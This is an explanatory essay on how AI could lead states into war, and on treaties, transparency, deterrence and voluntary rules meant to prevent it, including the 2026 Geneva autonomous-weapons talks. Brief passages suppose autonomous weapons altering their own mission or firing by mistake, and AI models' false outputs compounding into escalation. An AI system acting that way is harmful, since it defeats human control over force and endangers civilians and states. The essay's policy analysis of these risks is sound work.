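# Preventing War Between States over AI: Law, Transparency and Deterrence

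## How AI could lead states into war

Artificial intelligence (AI) could lead states into war in several ways. A government might misjudge how strong AI has made a rival. It might attack early because it fears that the rival's next systems will leave it unable to defend itself. Or a clash between automated forces might spread faster than leaders can follow. Most concern is about the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and both have nuclear weapons.

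Officials and researchers have proposed many ways to lower these risks, most of which fall into three groups. The first, law and norms, includes a treaty on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) and a rule that only humans may decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The second, transparency, would have rivals share more information through alert channels, agreed procedures or inspections of data centres. The third combines deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening to punish it or by making it unlikely to succeed, with reassurance that a state which holds back will not suffer for it. Whether any of these proposals would work depends on why wars start, which political scientists have a well-developed theory to explain.

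### Why war is a puzzle

Governments know before a war that it will take lives and money. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that this makes war between rational states hard to explain, because the two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever outcome the fighting produced and kept what the war destroyed. An explanation must therefore show why they missed a settlement that both would have preferred, as well as why a leader expected to gain from fighting. Fearon left out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others bear the losses, though he thought the second kind matter a great deal in practice.

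Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a piece of territory. A war would cost each side 10, the winner would take everything, and A would win with probability 0.6. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves up to 70 for A. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. Political scientists call this set of settlements the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the costs of war are *c* for A and *d* for B, the range runs from *p* − *c* to *p* + *d*, so its width is the combined cost of fighting, *c* + *d*.

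*The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) found that military AI could push this calculation in opposite directions. Replacing soldiers with machines lowers the cost of war. If each side's cost fell from 10 to 5, the range in the example would shrink to between 55 and 65. But AI also helps an army destroy enemy forces efficiently, which raises the enemy's costs, and drones have contributed to a long war of attrition in Ukraine. AI can also raise the value of what states might fight over, which makes the costs of war relatively smaller. Taiwan, for example, makes many of the world's advanced chips, so it may matter more to the United States as AI grows in importance.

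As long as the range has any width, however, rational states have a deal available. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from finding it or keeping to it. Fearon considered three obstacles: private information, commitment problems, and prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell cut the list to two by arguing that the third is a commitment problem. States could draw lots for such a prize at the odds that war would give them, and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser might refuse to honour the draw.

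### Private information

Suppose the prize is again 100, but the two sides disagree about their strength. A believes it would win with probability 0.8, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war and demands at least that much. B believes A's chance is only 0.5, so B expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war and will concede at most 60. No deal is possible because the disagreement is worth 30, more than the 20 that peace would save. If it were worth less than 20, the two sides could still agree.

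Fearon reasoned that rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this must come from private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or exaggerate. If the two sides could share it, they would find the deals open to them, but neither can take the other's word. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had already discounted such talk. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

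Fearon's other case is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. It could not simply tell Russia this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. Actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing than words, but largely because they make war more likely, a risk that a bluffing state would hesitate to take.

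AI is likely to make this kind of misjudgement more common, because states cannot count it as they count missiles. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of separate and often opposed papers for the research organisation RAND on the rivalry over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In her paper, the political scientist Sarah Kreps observes that progress in AI sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, which outsiders can hardly assess. Satellite images give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity, but Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that the algorithms running there are far harder to identify from afar. Delaney thinks spies inside a rival's leading project could fill much of the gap.

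*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that both sides may expect to win because one of them does not know that hackers have already broken into its systems. Many AI weapons would also depend on speed, stealth and surprise, as Lindsay notes, so a state that reveals such a capability to deter a rival gives the rival a chance to prepare against it. Japan faced the same problem with Russia in 1904. Sending machines also reveals little about a state's resolve. A government that sends drones may be choosing the most effective weapon, or it may be unwilling to lose soldiers, and its opponent cannot tell which.

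Rendall and colleagues consider existing assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and frequently wrong, so a government may not know what its own systems would do in a war. Two states could then share all their private information and still disagree. Fearon allowed for such disagreements but attributed them to the limits of human reasoning in a complex world. Disclosure would do less to resolve them than it would for disagreements caused by ordinary military secrets.

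### Commitment problems

Even states that know everything about each other can go to war if they face a commitment problem, where a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

Suppose a prize worth 100 is at stake in each of four periods, starting today, for a total of 400. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today and 0.8 from the next period on. If there is a war, the winner takes that period's prize and all later ones, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If B fights today, it can expect half of 400, less 10, which is 190. If B waits, A can give it at most today's whole prize of 100. In the next period, A could fight for the remaining 300 and expect 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230. A will not settle for less than that, which leaves B at most 70 over the last three periods. Waiting therefore gets B at most 170, so B does better by fighting now, even if A would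 concede the whole prize today.

The war is still wasteful, because it leaves each side with 190, when an equal split would have given each 200. A would gladly promise B that split. But even after handing over all of today's prize, A would have to leave B another 100 later. A would then keep only 200, when it could get 230 by fighting. Both sides can foresee this, so B can't rely on the promise.

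This is preventive war, which a state begins now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is strong, even if it does not expect an invasion. It also need not think the rival wicked or dishonest, since the incentive to break the deal comes from the situation. Better information does not help, because neither side is mistaken about anything. Powell illustrated the limits of information with Britain in the 1930s, which made repeated concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and went to war after it had become surer of them.

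The speed of the shift matters a great deal, because Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when power moves within one period by more than the amount that peace saves. In the example, what A could get by fighting rises by 40, from 190 to 230, while peace saves 20. In a second case, A's chance climbs to the same 0.8 in steps, and B takes 80 of the prize today, then 60, 40 and 20 in the later periods. The table shows what each side can expect from each period to the end.

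| Period | A's chance of winning | A if it fights | A if it settles | B if it fights | B if it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 | 190 | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Second | 0.6 | 170 | 180 | 110 | 120 |
| Third | 0.7 | 130 | 140 | 50 | 60 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 20 |

When a rival grows stronger step by step, there is time to adjust the terms, so neither side ever gains by fighting, even though B ends up just as weak as before.

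The risk of preventive war may therefore depend on whether AI advances steadily or in sudden leaps. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI. If the benefits of AI appear gradually, the state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting, but it has a much stronger reason to cripple its rival's programme first if they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cyber security and ordinary elsewhere.

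The most extreme leap would be to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost all mental work. Rendall and colleagues think it could come quickly if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Delaney fears that the first state to develop it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Other states can normally punish a government that breaks a treaty, at least by cutting trade and cooperation, but they could do little against a state with such a lead. Delaney puts the chance of such an advantage, for a country that develops superintelligence alone, above one half. A reader who had studied the same question put it below one in ten. Both figures are guesses, and the wide gap between them suggests how little anyone knows.

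In his paper for the RAND collection, James Fearon himself argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, which makes a leap in AI much less decisive than it sounds. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. Analysts differ on how likely a preventive attack is, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they saw clear signs of it.

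The fear of falling behind also feeds the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. The others arm in response, and the first state then feels less safe too. Kreps thinks AI sharpens the dilemma because states cannot easily observe or verify one another's capabilities, and tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell what a technology is for. Fearon warned in earlier work, however, that the security dilemma explains why states arm, but leads to war only in combination with private information or a commitment problem, because even two heavily armed states still have a bargaining range.

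A first-strike advantage creates its own commitment problem. In the one-period example, suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.5 if B did. A then needs at least 60 to refrain from attacking and B will concede no more than 60, so the range of deals both would accept shrinks to a single point. Fearon doubted that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thought it more plausible that they leave less room for agreement when something else has already gone wrong, as in 1914. With AI, the main concern is that a state, or its enemy, might come to think the state could destroy the enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike.

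### Inadvertent escalation

Fearon and Powell wrote about wars that at least one side chooses. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows through accident, error or misreading, without leaders deciding to widen it. It needs separate treatment because it can occur even when a peaceful settlement exists that both sides would keep, if they run out of time to reach it or never learn that they need one.

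AI could lead states into war chiefly by speeding up decisions. Pruet and colleagues list faster decision cycles among the main uncertainties for international security, and they warn that this speed can undermine stability and set off escalation spirals. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders in a crisis to be under time pressure while facing huge streams of AI-generated data, some of it perhaps false and planted by third parties. They also fear that governments, especially weaker ones that are losing ground, might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Because of that prospect, researchers have tested language models in simulated crises.

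Errors by AI systems make faster decisions more dangerous. Kreps, who is optimistic about AI on the whole, concedes that a model's occasional false outputs could drive escalation if officials trusted them and the errors compounded over several steps of a decision. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI built to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. So far, the case for this route to war rests on reasoning and Cold War close calls, not on any war that automation is known to have caused.

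### The case that AI could make war less likely

Some of the same capabilities could also favour peace, and Kreps makes the fullest argument for this. She sees the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at one another's progress. AGI itself could simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade and forecast how a rival was likely to interpret a given move. If several governments ran such simulations with common assumptions and formats, they might come to share rough estimates of a crisis's consequences, even while they distrusted each other's intentions. Kreps therefore favours a faster race, provided that it is also more open.

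Rendall and colleagues oppose racing to build AGI, but they write that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to emotion and misperception. They add that it might let states make binding commitments, which would remove the main cause of preventive war. Pruet and colleagues report that AI can already forecast world events about as accurately as experts.

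The argument is strongest for honest mistakes about how a rival will react. It is weaker where states have reason to deceive, because a forecast still depends on facts that a rival is hiding. AI might uncover some of those facts. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it could infer secrets from unprotected information, but they add that this work might happen inside a small data centre that outsiders cannot observe. Better knowledge can also embolden a state by convincing it that it would win. Openness is also hard for rivals. Kreps acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not.

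Timing is also a problem for her proposal. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. By October 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, many people expected it within a decade and a few thought it had already arrived. A shorter wait means less of the ambiguity that worries Kreps, but also leaves governments less time to build the shared systems her proposal depends on.

### Matching remedies to causes

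Transparency is the natural remedy for private information. If A and B in the first example could both learn that A's true chance was 0.6, they would find the deals between 50 and 70. Transparency helps much less with a commitment problem, where both sides already have the facts. It may even do harm, as Delaney warns, because a state that learns how far ahead its rival is may become more frightened.

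Solving commitment problems requires changing what each side stands to gain or lose, which is what deterrence and reassurance are meant to do. In the four-period example with the sudden jump, suppose each side would lose 25 rather than 10 in a war. B would get 175 by fighting today and could get as much as 185 by waiting, so it would no longer have to choose war. Nuclear retaliation raises the losses from war far more than that, if the weapons can survive a first strike.

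Mueller distinguishes three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI programme. The state can protect its facilities so that an attack is unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival something that makes peace more attractive. Threats work badly against sabotage or cyberattacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build on the protective approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposing to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Reassurance matters because a rival that expects ruin whatever it does has no reason to show restraint. A rising state may also gain by limiting its own new strength. Fearon pointed to the older European practice of "compensation", in which a state that had gained territory let others gain some too, giving them less reason to attack.

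Law and norms are best suited to preventing inadvertent escalation, because rules can keep people in charge of the gravest decisions and restrict the weapons most likely to act on an error. The families of remedies do not correspond exactly to the causes of war, though. An alert channel is a form of transparency, but its main use is to stop an accident from growing, and an agreed limit on AI could slow the power shifts behind preventive war. The realistic aim is to make war less likely, since no remedy can rule it out. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given crisis ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance.

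Four questions help in judging any particular proposal:

1. Which cause of war does it address?
2. Can each side see whether the other complies?
3. Does keeping to it serve each side's own interest?
4. Would Washington and Beijing accept it?

Compliance is especially hard to check for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in the RAND collection that civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Self-interest matters because no world government can enforce an agreement, and a state that would gain by cheating will sooner or later be tempted to. A proposal might pass the other three tests and still fail on acceptance. Miles Brundage described relations between the two countries in 2025 as acrimonious and saw little appetite for joint efforts to reduce risk.

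## The Geneva talks on a treaty for autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapon systems in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty opened for signature in 1981 whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026 most of them wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the parties agreed only to spend two more years drafting a text whose legal status they left open. The campaign for a treaty grew out of concern for civilians, and whether a treaty would also make war between states less likely is a separate question.

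### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, already applies to autonomous weapons, as the expert group leading the Geneva talks has agreed. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to check that a target is military and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

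Suppose an army launches a drone that circles for hours and dives on any radar it detects. Over an empty desert, the commander can be fairly confident that it will hit only air defences. Near a town, the radar may stand beside a hospital, and the drone cannot weigh the value of the radar against the lives of the patients. The law puts the duty on the people who launch the drone, who must not do so unless they can foresee the circumstances well enough to know that the attack will stay lawful.

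States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, must also review each new weapon to decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, though it reviews its weapons under its own rules. These reviews are a weak check on autonomous weapons because each state examines its own weapons and need not publish the result, and because a software update may later change how a weapon behaves.

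Russia argues that existing law is enough. According to Jurist, a legal news service, a majority of governments at the November conference said that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

### What a treaty would add

Most proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The fullest version is the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand.

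The chair explained a later version of this definition on the group's last day in September 2026, in a session the United Nations transcribed automatically. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets themselves, but a weapon that selects its own targets from a whole class of objects, such as tanks, falls within the definition.

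The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Almost all of this is illegal already. Anything new lies mainly in the regulations, under which states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
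- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself;
- test it in realistic simulations and train the people who use it.

These measures would turn broad principles into instructions that an engineer or officer could follow. They are also the legally weakest part of the draft, because it introduces them with "should".

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The December draft contains no such ban, although it encourages states to restrict these weapons to military objects.

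### AI that recommends targets

Much of the AI that armed forces use in targeting may fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, because a person still gives the order to fire. The leading example comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

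One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) in Outlook India. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

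If Amodei's description is right, a human operator intervened before each attack, so the draft definition would not cover Maven. The rules of distinction and precaution would still bind the people who approved the targets. But human approval could become a formality at 1,000 targets in a day, an average of one every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many officers can work in parallel and they may have approved some targets well in advance. The December draft asks states to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for weapons that meet the definition.

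### From 2013 to the report of September 2026

The CCW's parties first took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the parties then created the expert group. In December 2021 they told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). Two years later they asked more specifically for a set of elements of an instrument, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

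The group met for 30 days over the next three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Towards the end, in one week in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate a treaty based on the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the price of consensus was a weaker text. Washington had sought flexibility in several areas, including human judgement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. Delegates gave their verdicts a week later at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations transcribed as its *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and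 that important paragraphs had gone. The French delegate listed subjects on which the report was incomplete:

- legal reviews of weapons that have been modified;
- limits on a system's ability to alter its own mission;
- the technical side of testing;
- accountability in practice.

The December draft had covered all four. The American delegate praised the report and said the group had simply needed more time on some of the same gaps, such as the review of modified weapons.

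Even this text had no legal force of its own. Before the group adopted it, Turkey's delegate said that the text created no new obligations and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty, according to the United Nations transcript.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh, from 16 to 20 November 2026, was the best chance so far to start treaty negotiations. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Under an Irish-led plan, states would hold 25 days of talks in 2027 and produce a draft protocol by the end of that year.

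Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the disruption to a dispute over observers' rights. Support for a treaty was still broad. Jurist reported that by midweek the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Edwards cites the coalition's wider count of 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against.

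A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the text over the next few days.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
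| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

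By two in the morning, the majority had given up on a treaty and settled for an "instrument", which might be no more than a political declaration. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The other states dropped those words too, and the conference ended just before 5:00.

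In September, according to the United Nations transcript, Russian diplomats said they saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, believed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States also prefers voluntary norms and national rules, but its delegates spoke less bluntly, asking for a mandate of several years, more meetings and further work on how existing law applies. Løvold describes both countries as gradually weakening the text in November. Because Russia held out until the end, the United States did not have to reveal whether it could have accepted the 2 a.m. version.

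Under the final mandate, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports both this view and campaigners' disappointment. The ministry has a point, since the parties asked for "possible measures" in 2021, "elements" in 2023 and now a whole instrument. But the mandate uses the same verb for the group's task as in 2021, and a single state can still block the text or, if the group agrees on one, block making it binding.

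### China's position

China often appears in accounts of these talks as a supporter of a ban. Its own documents support that description only for a very small class of weapons. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which a treaty should prohibit, and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

1. It carries a payload large enough to kill.
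2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

China would ban only weapons that have all five of these features, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* noted. A weapon that has the first four but does not learn would therefore fall outside the ban, as would one that learns and kills at random but has an off switch. Few generals would want a weapon with all five, and existing law already forbids such a weapon because it attacks without regard to its target.

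China considers even highly autonomous weapons acceptable as long as people can suspend them at any time and they respect distinction, proportionality and precaution. It would let each country decide on its own measures for these weapons. They are the ones armies want, so on this part of the debate China's position is close to those of Russia and the United States.

China is also cautious about timing. The *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states have agreed on working definitions and on what the rules should cover. The September report arguably met the first condition by supplying an agreed definition. China welcomed that report but did not call for a mandate to negotiate a treaty at the preparatory meeting. Its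 delegate asked only for a mandate acceptable to all, which in practice required Russia's agreement.

### Whether a treaty would prevent war

Such a treaty could prevent war mainly by reducing inadvertent escalation. An autonomous boat might mistake a rival's manoeuvre for an attack, open fire and start a clash that neither government wanted. Limits on where a weapon operates, for how long and how often it may fire would contain the damage. If people could also switch it off, they might stop the fighting before the other side responded. A system that can rewrite its own mission is especially dangerous in a crisis, because its owner may be unable to predict what it will do. Limits on such systems, which were among the subjects France found missing in September, therefore matter for peace as well as for civilians.

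However, diplomats wrote these rules to protect civilians, and states often go to war over attacks on their armed forces. A strike on a rival's destroyer could meet the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precaution and still start a war. The December draft recommends restricting autonomous weapons to military objects, but that would not keep them away from a rival's warships. The UN Charter forbids states to attack one another, but a government whose machine fired by mistake would not have decided to attack anyone.

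Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so most of the draft's limits on use would take effect only once fighting had begun. The rules on design and testing are more useful for preventing war, because they would shape the weapons that states send on patrol in peacetime. Agreed procedures for encounters at sea and in the air deal more directly with the moment when fighting could start.

A treaty along these lines would do little about the other causes of war. It would not limit the number or quality of autonomous weapons, so a state could still gain a sudden advantage and tempt a rival to attack first. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, raised this concern in 2021, saying that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. Neither China's five-part ban nor the expert group's draft would stop a state from seeking such superiority.

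Drafting the treaty might still help rivals understand each other. The American delegate proposed in September that states exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons, and called this a way to build confidence. A navy that knew how a rival's autonomous boats respond to a warning shot would be less likely to misread them. But states could include such exchanges in voluntary rules, without a treaty.

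### Verification and military advantage

Compliance with a treaty would be very hard to verify. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it strikes depends on its software. Inspectors cannot judge that software from the outside, and technicians can change it overnight. A definition based on capability makes verification slightly easier, because a state could not excuse an autonomous mode by promising never to use it, but inspectors would still have to find that mode. The December draft provides for no inspections. States would review their own weapons, investigate their own incidents and exchange information if they wished. Turkey's delegate insisted in September that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

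Supporters can answer that the laws of war have rarely depended on inspectors. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China names as a model, has no inspection system, and states have largely kept to it. But an army gives up little by forgoing a laser that blinds people. Autonomy is far more useful, because a drone that can find its own target keeps working after the enemy has jammed its radio link. China's working paper lists less dependence on people and better survival on the battlefield among the purposes of autonomy. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes Russian and American resistance to the wish to develop such weapons with fewer restrictions.

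Without inspections, the rules most likely to last are those that armies would want anyway. A commander has good reason to prefer a weapon that stays in its area, obeys an order to stop and does not attack friendly troops. A limit on the number of targets it may attack is less likely to last, since in a large battle the side that ignored the limit would gain.

### Routes around the veto

The consensus rule has made the CCW slow. Apart from a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, its parties have agreed on no new weapons law for about 30 years. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules for AI weapons will now have to pursue them elsewhere. States have done this before. After CCW talks produced only partial limits on landmines, Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban in 1997. Norway led a similar effort that banned cluster munitions in 2008.

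The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions changed the behaviour of many countries, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A ban protects civilians in the countries that join it, but it does little to prevent a war between great powers that have not joined.

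The UN General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by vote. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. A second, resolution 79/62 of December 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York open to all UN members. These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can also open treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty over the objections of a few. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

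Many governments are reluctant to move the talks out of Geneva. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive. India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between several bodies, and so did South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate. They fear rules that the major military powers do not join, as happened with the landmine treaty.

The Arms Trade Treaty suggests the outcome could be less bleak, at least for China. China abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, but joined in 2020 and now lists it among the obligations it says it strictly fulfils. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and in 2019 announced that it no longer intended to.

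## Voluntary rules for military AI

States can also adopt rules for military AI without a treaty, by endorsing a text that has no legal force. Each government signs for itself, so none can veto the text for the others. The two main efforts date from a summit in The Hague in February 2023. One is a declaration that the United States drafted, and the other is a series of summits that the Netherlands started and now runs with South Korea. Neither has much support today from the United States or China, the two states that matter most. The United States has suspended its work on the declaration, which China never endorsed, and both countries declined to sign the latest summit document.

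### The Political Declaration

American officials unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023 and released an updated text that November, with the first endorsements from other states. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that it applies to any military use of AI, including weapons, intelligence analysis, advice to commanders and payroll. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the text.

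The declaration has ten measures. The ones that bear most directly on the risk of war ask states to:

- put senior officials in charge of overseeing the development and deployment of high-consequence systems;
- give each system well-defined uses, and test it for those uses throughout its life;
- train the people who use a system or approve its use, so that they know its limits and do not trust it too readily;
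- build in safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Under the second measure, officers should not use an image-recognition system to identify ships at sea if engineers have tested it only on tanks in a desert.

Under another measure, states should make their methods, data and documentation open to audit, but only by their own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks stress that the measure gives outsiders no such right. Endorsing states also promise to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and each decides for itself what is appropriate.

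Support grew quickly at first. The United States announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and a Pentagon official put the number at 51 the following January, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 54 by March 2024. At the March meeting, officials from the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. China had not joined, the South China Morning Post noted.

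The United States has since suspended its efforts on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The declaration's text does not make the other states' pledges depend on American participation, but those states have lost the government that organised their meetings.

### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Each of the three summits so far has produced a document that states could endorse. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

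The 2023 *Call to Action* from The Hague was the vaguest of the voluntary rules. According to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*, its signatories committed to developing and using military AI in line with their legal obligations and without undermining international security. The 2024 *Blueprint for Action* from Seoul set out principles on human control and accountability.

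The third document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), from A Coruña in Spain, is about putting those principles into practice. It asks states to write testing requirements into their procurement rules, review new weapons for legality, keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents. It also covers AI that only advises people, which a treaty on autonomous weapons may leave out, and says such systems should support human judgement, not replace it. The document warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might arrive before people can develop ways to check that it is safe.

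The most useful part of *Pathways to Action* for preventing war is a short list of confidence-building measures, steps that lower the risk of misreading without limiting anyone's forces. States could exchange their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint table-top exercises, visit one another's facilities and consider crisis-communication arrangements. The measures are all voluntary, and the document qualifies both the information exchanges and the visits with the phrase "consistent with national security".

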